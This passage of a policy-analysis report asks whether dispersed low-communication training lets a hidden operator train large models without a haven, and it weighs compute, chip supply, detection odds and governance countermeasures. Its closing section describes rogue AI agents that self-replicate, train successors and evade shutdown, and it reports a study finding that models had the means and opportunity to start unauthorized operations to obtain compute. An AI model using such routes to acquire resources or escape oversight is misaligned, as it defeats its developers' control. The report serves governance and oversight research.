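| Inflection-2 | 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | High |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Not stated |

The figures for closed models are often rough. When a developer gives no details, Epoch may infer the compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

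Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in the second half of 2026, more than a year after its release. But neither Epoch nor the developers seem to have published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives an informal guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. That figure is plausible, and even a little low if the largest runs have kept growing about fivefold a year, the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

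More training compute doesn't always mean a better model. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, although it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments.

### Adding up the sites

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At 40% utilization, one site therefore performs

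100 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about three-quarters of the compute that went into Covenant-72B, the largest dispersed pretraining run so far.

Ten such sites perform 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch's curve gives an efficiency penalty of 1.6 for ten sites, which reduces this to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP, between the training compute of DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2.5-72B. A hundred sites perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a penalty of 2.5 reduces this to 1.4 × 10²⁵, between the training compute of Inflection-2 and GPT-4. Ten times as many chips give only 6.4 times as much effective compute.

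Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 8,400 sites and 840,000 chips. The penalty would be 5.8, so the chips would perform 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and more than four-fifths of their work would be wasted. In one data centre, the same chips could finish a run of Grok 4's size in 17 days.

These totals slightly overstate what an operator could pool, because they assume that sites spend almost no time waiting for each other and they ignore memory limits. A site with 100 H100s can hold a model of at most 500 billion parameters, about a quarter of the best size for a run like Grok 4's.

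The next table varies the duration and the penalty. The "joint law" is the somewhat steeper curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their DiLoCo experiments. The last row assumes that the penalty grows as fast as it did in tests of IsoLoCo with 128 replicas of a very small model.

| Assumptions | Ten sites (FLOP) | A hundred sites (FLOP) | Sites needed for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days, Epoch's curve | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 8,400 |
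| 200 days, Epoch's curve | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| One year, Epoch's curve | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 |
| 100 days, no penalty | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |
| 100 days, joint law | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 14,400 |
| 100 days, growth as in the IsoLoCo test | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 190,000 |

With ten sites, duration matters more than the penalty. Running for a year instead of 100 days nearly quadruples the total, while the most pessimistic penalty cuts it by only about a third compared with Epoch's curve. With thousands of sites, the penalty matters most by far. Matching Grok 4 takes between 1,400 and 190,000 sites, depending on how the penalty grows. The upper figure, which would require 19 million chips, is probably far too pessimistic for a large model, but the figure of 8,400 is also an extrapolation based on very little evidence.

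The penalty could also grow faster with the number of sites than any in the table. One formula that Charles and colleagues tested would allow each extra site to multiply the penalty by the same factor. If that factor is chosen so that eight sites have a penalty of 1.5, pooled compute peaks at 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with about 17 sites, and each site after that reduces it. MuLoCo's good result with 16 replicas suggests that large models don't reach such a peak that early, but it is unknown whether they reach one at a few hundred sites.

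A longer run or larger sites would reduce the number of sites an operator needs, which also reduces the DiLoCo penalty. With 10,000 chips at each site, the operator would need about 28 sites and 280,000 chips to match Grok 4's training compute, a third as many chips as with small sites. Much larger runs would be possible if spending were not a constraint. Epoch AI outlines a plan for data centres beside 23 gas power plants and calculates that their 3.7 million GPUs could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's compute, in about 100 days. Those sites would avoid the DiLoCo penalty because they would exchange gradients at every step over private fibre.

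### How algorithmic progress lowers the bar

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time because developers find better training methods and prepare better text. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from the better text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a rate of about 3x a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

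Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates from 1.1x to 300x. Its author's best guess is 10x, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x.

One study shows why the range is so wide. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and placed 179 models on it. Separating better methods from more compute required an estimate of how much ability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same. Only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data for this. The first two implied that compute requirements fell 5x and 4x a year, while the third implied 20x. The study's central estimate is 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

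The most relevant rate for a hidden operator is how quickly others can match an ability that a leading company has already reached. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers know that the goal is possible and can train on text written by the stronger model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, estimates this rate by tracking the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of benchmark scores between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x.

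The results for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year, which a critic in the comments took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. The critic's own forecast implied that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, would fall about 13x in a year. That is not far from MIRI's overall estimate of 20x, which takes other evidence into account and has an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

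The difference between these rates matters a lot for small sites. The table shows how long after Grok 4's release in July 2025 a 100-day run could match its ability, based on Epoch's curve for the penalty.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Ten sites | A hundred sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 7.9 years | 5.2 years |
| 3x | 5.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 10x | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 20x | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |

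If training methods improve 3x a year, ten sites would reach Grok 4's level in mid-2030, or in late 2027 at 10x a year. By then the best models would also have improved, because leading companies benefit from the same kind of progress and keep adding compute. Small sites can therefore eventually reach any fixed level of ability without ever getting close to the best models.

Some recent models are evidence for the faster rates. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Ai2's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report credits careful selection of the training text. Matching a larger model on several benchmarks is still much easier than matching it on everything. A 32-billion-parameter model needs only seven 80 GB chips per replica, so memory wouldn't limit small sites.

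There is also some evidence that small training runs benefit less from new methods than large ones do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without certain innovations. Earlier work had estimated that compute requirements fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold reduction at small scale. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older design grew with compute.

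This finding is less reassuring than it sounds. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results were extrapolated from those to about 10²³ FLOP. Ten sites pooling their compute would be well above that level and would already get most of the benefit. The finding matters more for the future, since the next big improvement might also help most at scales that small sites can't reach. Epoch AI points out that the experiments also left out better data and post-training, which a small operator can copy fairly easily.

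A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes less useful to governments over time. Suppose a law requires developers to report any run above 10²⁵ FLOP because of what models trained at that level could do in 2023. If the compute needed for the same abilities falls 3x a year, a run of about 4 × 10²³ FLOP could produce them by 2026. Meanwhile, more and more ordinary commercial models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. A government that wanted to keep covering the same abilities would have to lower the threshold every year, and would then have far more runs to review.

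Progress elsewhere also makes it less useful to pretrain an outdated model in secret. The MIRI post gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. About 20 small sites could supply that much compute if each had enough memory, but DeepSeek has already released the model for anyone to download. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model of October 2026 was only 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

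### Where the chips would come from

Epoch AI uses Folding@home and Bitcoin as examples, which correspond to training runs of about 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, respectively. Folding@home's volunteers supplied 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at their peak, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Bitcoin mining machines can't train models, so the Bitcoin figure assumes the same money was spent on AI chips instead.

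Neither total includes the efficiency penalty. Epoch's own figure, a sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites, would reduce the Folding@home run to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the Bitcoin run to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. So even a dispersed network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin would only match the training compute of Grok 4.

The world's AI chips could supply much more in theory. Epoch AI puts the stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and many may sit idle for long periods. The 840,000 chips needed to match Grok 4 from small sites would be about 5% of that stock. For comparison, the largest known data centre, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. But Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If their chips were unavailable, the operator would need almost a fifth of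 everyone else's.

Because of this scarcity, Epoch expects chips to limit dispersed training more than bandwidth will. It estimates that smaller messages would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1, which implies 64 times as much compute. Sending data while the chips keep working would allow another factor of four, bringing the total to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 5 × 10²⁴ once the positions of the entries sent are counted. That is enough for ten small sites and perhaps for a hundred, but it is 30 to 100 times less than was used to train Grok 4. Faster connections would help, but Epoch's view that chips are scarce is better supported than its view that bandwidth allows training at the frontier, which goes further than its worked example.

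Companies that build these networks are more optimistic. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is "no core technical blocker" to training among volunteers, and Gensyn's *GPT@Home* cites SETI and Folding@home, which borrowed computing time from home computers, as encouraging precedents. Both companies have a commercial interest in the idea. Epoch gives their case some support, since it thinks dispersed runs could keep growing 20-fold a year for another three to six years. But Pluralis is responding to doubts about whether the technology works, and even if it does, the networks would still need to find enough chips.

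A better argument for faster growth is that chips are becoming much more plentiful. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equal to 2 million H100s, more than twice what 8,400 small sites would need. This makes any fixed amount of training compute easier to reach, but not the frontier. The world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3x a year, according to the Stanford HAI report, while compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. To keep up, a network would need a larger share of the world's chips each year.

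Folding@home's record shows how much computing power people will donate, but a rich hidden operator could buy that much. About 6,000 H100s at 40% utilization would match it. New Carlisle cost around $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent including the building, so 6,000 would cost roughly $300 million. At the same price, ten small sites would cost $50 million, a hundred would cost $500 million, and 8,400 would cost $42 billion. Small sites would probably cost more per chip.

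Bitcoin is misleading in the opposite direction, because its $30 billion came from many miners who invested their own money in the hope of profit. A hidden operator can't openly invite strangers to do the same.

Smuggling is a closer comparison. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, $3 billion would buy about 60,000. Spread over 600 small sites, these could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in 100 days, nearly three times GPT-4's compute but an eighth of Grok 4's. This estimate is very rough because the smuggling is inferred from mismatched trade records. The chips also probably went to many buyers over two years, and a single operator would have needed to obtain them all.

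## Whether pooling removes the need for one large haven

The evidence supports the claim that a hidden operator no longer needs a single large site for training runs of moderate size. Worries about dispersed training often mix this with a second claim, that the operator no longer needs a haven in weakly governed territory. That claim is much more doubtful, because spreading chips over many places doesn't make the operation legal in any of them. Without a haven, the operator has to keep every site secret for as long as it needs the chips.

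Most developers don't need a haven, because few governments forbid large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the United States dropped its own reporting requirement in January 2025. Whether pooling removes the need for a haven matters for operators that a government would want to stop. They might be barred from buying chips under export controls, planning a crime, or breaking a future international agreement that limits training.

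### The argument in four premises

The case that such an operator could do without a large haven rests on four premises:

1. The training run still works when the operator spreads it over many sites.
2. The operator can get enough chips, money and staff.
3. Governments are less likely to stop many small sites than one large one.
4. A haven offers nothing else that the operator needs.

The first premise is the best supported. Douillard reported that Google has trained a model across four American regions, and Covenant-72B was trained on about 17 servers at a time. An efficiency penalty of a factor of 1.5 to 2 is a reasonable assumption for 10 to 20 sites. The premise therefore holds for runs of around 10²⁴ FLOP and perhaps 10²⁵. Nobody has tested it with the thousands of small sites that a run like Grok 4's would need.

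The second premise is weaker, because dispersal raises the number of chips a run needs and most of the world's chips have known owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to show that about 78% of frontier AI chips belong to companies Epoch could name. Another 6% or so are in China, and the remaining 17% belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the chips in this last group, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

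A million chips is slightly more than the 840,000 H100s that small sites would need to match Grok 4, but one operator would have to control nearly all of them, and they probably have many owners. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP across ten sites with 100 H100s each would need only about a thousandth of the million. A scarcity of chips is therefore a serious obstacle to frontier training but a minor one to a run of that size.

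### Fifty small sites compared with one large one

The third premise is less obvious than it seems. A small site is harder to notice than a large one, but an operator with fifty sites gives the authorities fifty chances to find something.

Suppose the authorities have a 2% chance of finding each site in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that they find at least one of the fifty is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), but on average they find only one, and the operator loses 2% of its capacity. The chance that they find five or more is about 0.3%. Training can continue without the missing sites, so losses on this scale would hardly slow the run.

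A single large site with the same 2% risk would also lose 2% of its capacity on average, but its operator would probably lose nothing and might lose everything. An operator with many small sites will probably lose a little and almost certainly keep the rest. Anyone who needs to finish a particular run would therefore prefer the small sites.

This advantage depends on each discovery staying isolated. If finding one site always led the authorities to the rest, the operator would have a 64% chance of losing everything, 32 times the risk with one large site. The yearly risk at each small site would have to fall to 0.04% to bring the total back down to 2%.

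Real cases would probably fall somewhere in between. If c is the chance that the discovery of one site exposes all the others, then

chance of losing the whole network in a year = 1 − (1 − 0.02 × c)⁵⁰

| Chance that one discovery exposes the rest | Chance of losing the whole network in a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 64% |

A large hidden site in an ordinary country would probably run a much higher risk than 2%. If its risk were 30%, the fifty sites would be safer as long as c was below about 36%. All these risks are illustrative, because hardly any hidden AI training sites have been recorded that could be used to estimate real ones.

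The value of c is likely to be fairly high. The sites have one owner, probably share sources of money, chips and staff, and must exchange data for the run to work. With DiLoCo and similar methods, each site holds a full copy of the model, so investigators who seized one site would learn what the operator was training and that other sites existed. They would then search harder, raising the risk to each remaining site above 2%.

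If training lasts only 100 days, the chance that the authorities find at least one of the fifty sites drops from 64% to 24%. But the operator also has to assemble the sites beforehand, and needs chips to run the model afterwards.

A haven's government won't close a large site, so discovery alone doesn't stop the training run. Other governments would have to apply pressure from outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would use export controls and sanctions against countries that don't join and would disrupt dangerous projects if other measures failed. A large, known site would be an easy target for disruption, and a government too weak to stop the operator may also be too weak to protect the site.

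So the third premise can be true or false depending on what the small sites are compared with. Fifty unconnected small sites are probably safer than one large hidden site in a country that enforces its laws. Whether they are safer than a large site in a haven depends on how far other countries would go to shut that site down.

### What a haven supplies and what dispersal can replace

A haven offers an operator three main things: space and power for all its chips, protection from the law, and physical security.

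Dispersal is a good substitute for a large power supply in one place, since smaller sites in different regions can each draw on spare capacity in their local grid. Companies already split training between data centres for this reason.

Dispersal can't replace legal protection. An operator that its host government tolerates can sign contracts, hire openly and import equipment, and its staff don't have to fear arrest. An operator in an ordinary country has to go without these advantages or deceive the people it deals with. Its secrecy can fail at any time, and every new supplier or employee adds to that risk.

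Dispersal has mixed effects on physical security. To stop a dispersed run, police or soldiers have to find and enter many buildings, and destroying one site doesn't destroy the model because every replica is a complete copy. But each site is easier to enter than a guarded compound in friendly territory, and in an ordinary country the police may need only a warrant.

The need for protection also outlasts the training run. Developing a model usually takes experiments before the main run and post-training after it, and using the model at scale takes still more chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that even freely available models need specialised computing power to run at scale, usually in large clusters, and that most people can't afford it. An operator that wanted one model for a limited purpose could perhaps shut down its sites after a few months, but one that wanted to keep improving and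 using its models would remain exposed for years.

The fourth premise is therefore false for most operators, which is the argument's main weakness. Pooling allows a haven to be small, but it does not remove the need for one.

Pooling might make weakly governed territories more useful. Few could supply a gigawatt of reliable electricity, but many could probably host a modest site. An operator could then spread a training run over several small havens, or put its most important sites in havens and the rest elsewhere. Governments that had watched only for one giant data centre would need to watch many more places, some in countries that didn't cooperate.

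### What governments can use against many sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a limit on AI training into three tasks. Governments have to keep known chips from being used to break the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored places, and find undeclared existing chips. The third task gets harder as the sites that matter get smaller. Large data centres stand out because of their cooling equipment and electricity use, while smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more buildings to check.

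The other two tasks depend much less on size. A government that tracks every chip from the factory doesn't need to recognise the building where it ends up. This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of data centres. It also notes that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so electricity use becomes a weaker clue over time.

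Yet Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they emphasize the first task more than the other two. That is the wrong emphasis for dispersed training, where the most worrying sites are those that no inspector knows about. As *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out, authorities can't inspect or shut down chips without knowing where they are.

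A chip registry gives each advanced chip an identity number and records who holds it, from manufacture to destruction. This is practical because so few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory those processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Ansari rates registries as feasible in the near term. Their main weakness is chips already sold, which governments would have to trace through sales records, declarations and intelligence work.

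Scher and colleagues would combine a registry with strict rules on use. Their proposed agreement would require all but very small groups of chips to be in monitored facilities, and every site in the examples above would be large enough to fall under this rule. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that ten small sites could exceed. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, far more than a hundred small sites could manage in 100 days. Whether dispersal threatens an agreement therefore depends heavily on the agreement's compute limit, which governments would face pressure to lower as training methods improve.

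**Location verification.** A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within 1,500 km. Replies to several servers narrow the area down. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, costing less than $1 million in total over several years. The method would usually show whether a chip had left the country it was sold to, which helps against smuggling. It is less useful for finding a particular building, and a missing reply shows only that something is wrong.

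**Checks on cloud customers.** An operator could rent chips instead of buying them, and spread a training run over several cloud companies. These companies already track how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Governments could require them to verify who their customers are, as banks must. Programs can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, these programs were right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to mislead them. The larger problem is that each company sees only its own part of a run, so these checks work well against dispersal only if companies share information. They don't apply to chips the operator owns.

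Whistleblowers are a bigger risk for a dispersed operator than for a centralized one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers, and each additional site brings more of all three. Suppose one large site needs 100 people who know enough to report it, while fifty small sites need five each, or 250 in total. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 63% for the large site and 92% for the small sites combined.

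Real people aren't so predictable, and some staff at a small site might not know what the chips are for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that the value of whistleblower programmes is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. But such programmes are relatively simple and could start soon, unlike many technical measures.

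Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence that governments could use to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The technical kinds give the most detail about what a chip is doing, but governments can mostly use them only on chips they already know about, and a hidden operator wouldn't disclose its chips. The other three are more promising for finding hidden sites. Baker and colleagues include large, decentralized collections of chips among the things governments would have to rule out.

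**Inspections.** Inspectors can visit declared sites regularly and suspicious ones at short notice. Ansari considers this ready to use but labour-intensive. Nobody can search every commercial building in a country, so inspections work best after one of the other methods has identified a place to search. Inspecting one discovered site could then lead to others.

The table compares how well these methods still work when an operator moves from one large site to many small ones. The assessments of readiness come from Ansari, except the one for whistleblower programmes, which comes from Baker and colleagues.

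| Method | Readiness | Effect of dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near term | Little effect on new chips |
| Location verification | Near term, using software | Little effect |
| Checks on cloud customers | Near term | Weaker unless companies share information |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Probably stronger, since more people know |
| Inspections | Ready | More places to visit |
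| Monitoring of power use | Ready for rough detection | Weaker |

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines how feasible it would be to evade regulation by dispersing a training run. To counter this, it recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of clusters.

### Disagreement over how serious the problem is

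Kryś and colleagues worry that dispersed training could let more people obtain powerful models, leave governments unable to shut a run down, and allow developers to avoid rules by splitting their work. In the last case, which they call compute structuring, a developer divides one large run into pieces, for example by using several cloud companies, so that no piece looks large enough to fall under a rule based on training compute. They think low-communication methods make this much easier, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They also think checks on cloud customers aren't improving fast enough to keep up.

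Splitting a large run into pieces doesn't make it legal, because a limit on total training compute applies to the sum of the pieces. But governments rely on developers to report that sum. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent way to check whether a reported figure is accurate or whether a developer has left out a run. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* had already argued that thresholds were good enough to get a few leading companies to talk to the government, but would probably not work for more demanding regulation.

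The concern that training runs would be hard to shut down applies mainly to open networks, in which strangers contribute chips and no one is in charge, so a government might have nobody to order to stop. But a single hidden operator has leaders whom the police can arrest and probably a few machines that coordinate the rest.

Despite these worries, Kryś and colleagues think limits on chips still have value. Large companies can adopt any improvement in dispersed training, and they have far more chips to use it with. If dispersed models remain well behind the best ones and society has good defences, governments may not need to intervene. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in dispersed training, which could use private data without moving it from its owners and could keep a few companies from gaining too much power.

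Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can control computing power, told Transformer that fears about dispersed training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even by combining several sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and cloud companies could share information about customers who split their work. Heim and Pilz also expected secret sites to need huge amounts of optical fibre, and the construction work to be easy to notice.

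The argument about ownership is still strong for frontier models. The argument about fibre is weaker now, since Google's four-region run needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between sites. Heim and Pilz were also considering the largest models, so their reassurance doesn't extend to an operator who needs only 10²⁴ FLOP. Transformer itself warned that reinforcement learning might make dispersed training more practical because it needs less communication, though Ege Erdil of Epoch AI cautioned that this was highly uncertain. The dispersed reinforcement learning runs since then suggest the warning was justified.

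Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology doubts that governments can control computing power at all. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he argues that what people call AI is a collection of applications running on a worldwide system of computers, networks, software and data. On this view, governments cannot regulate AI separately and would have to control the whole system. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he concludes that many proposals either are unworkable or would concentrate power to an extraordinary degree.

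Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, made a more specific case in June 2026, after Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that every government and computer company would have to take part, although each would gain by cheating. Rival powers wouldn't let each other inspect their most advanced systems, and even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, nobody could force a large and powerful country to stop. An effective pause would also require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide.

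The chips that matter for training come from a handful of factories and mostly go to a few companies, so the wide availability of ordinary computers is a weak objection to controlling large-scale training. A much better objection, which has little to do with dispersal, is that a major power could refuse to close a large data centre. Such a country would be the most secure haven for an operator, and chip registries and location checks wouldn't help, because everybody could already see the data centre.

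Dispersal does strengthen Mueller's objection about surveillance, because a government that has to worry about smaller clusters must watch more ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that enforcement becomes more expensive as limits fall, because more people become able to break them. A limit low enough to catch every modest site would affect many universities and ordinary firms, while one that only large companies can reach would intrude on very few people.

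Some developers of dispersed training see its resistance to control as an advantage. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that such training would reduce the risks from frontier AI overall, though he acknowledges that it gets around centralized governance and may leave no way to switch a model off. Long founded Pluralis, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. His argument also concerns open networks that anyone can join, whereas a secret network with one owner would be just as hard to control without being open.

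### States, criminal groups and AI systems acting alone

A state doesn't need to find a haven, because it makes the laws in its own territory. It would disperse a training run for other reasons, such as hiding a breach of an international agreement or making its computing power harder to destroy. It also has the best chance of succeeding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it difficult but feasible for a state to secretly set up the necessary power supply. A state can also close its airspace to foreign aircraft, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, and can punish people who reveal the project.

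But a state that has promised not to train large models has more to lose from a single discovery. In the fifty-site example, it would keep 98% of its capacity on average, but other countries would have a 64% chance each year of catching it cheating. If the state cares about the agreement's benefits or fears retaliation, that risk matters more than the lost capacity. Inspectors don't need to find every site, or even prove what happened at one. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as governments do with nuclear weapons. Ansari likewise argues that equipment for checking compliance needs to make tampering visible, which is easier than making it impossible.

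A criminal group has no territory or diplomats. It would benefit most from a haven, mainly because a haven protects people as well as chips, but it is the operator least likely to need a large training run. To get help with fraud or hacking, it can adapt an open-weight model at one site, which takes far less compute than pretraining. Ten sites with 100 H100s each would cost about $50 million, and a model trained across them would probably be worse than one the group could download.

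If a criminal group did build such a network, one discovery would probably damage it more than it would damage a state's network. The police could question suspects, follow payments and ask other countries for help. A rich group with political protection would be harder to stop, but it would already have something close to a haven.

The third possible operator is an AI system acting without anyone's permission. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between self-copying AI agents that people release deliberately and agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, calls the second case rogue replication. The paper says that a rogue agent would face additional barriers, but that once copies had spread, there would be "no single off switch".

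AI agents could spread copies of themselves without fast connections or a single site, because each copy can run separately. But to train a stronger successor, they would face the same limits as a human operator: the efficiency penalty, the memory each replica needs and, above all, the number of chips. They would also have to pay for the chips, keep them running and avoid the police without being able to visit a site or sign a contract in person. Renting chips or recruiting human helpers would be the obvious ways around this, which makes checks on cloud customers especially important for this kind of operator.

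An AI system might not need outside chips at first. In 2026, METR studied what AI models could get away with inside the companies that had built them. According to Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, models at all four companies studied had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized operations, for example to obtain more computing power. An AI system that used its developer's own data centre would have space, power and physical security without a haven or a network of hidden sites, though the developer could switch the chips off if it noticed. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, the researchers didn't think any of these models could hide such activity on a larger scale, but warned that this might change without better security and monitoring.

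Governments would also respond differently to an AI system than to a state or a criminal group. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack. Partway through, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because the answer shaped what other countries could do. Threats and sanctions can influence a state, and the police can arrest a criminal. To stop an AI system that nobody commands, governments would have to find the chips it was using and get their owners to disconnect them.
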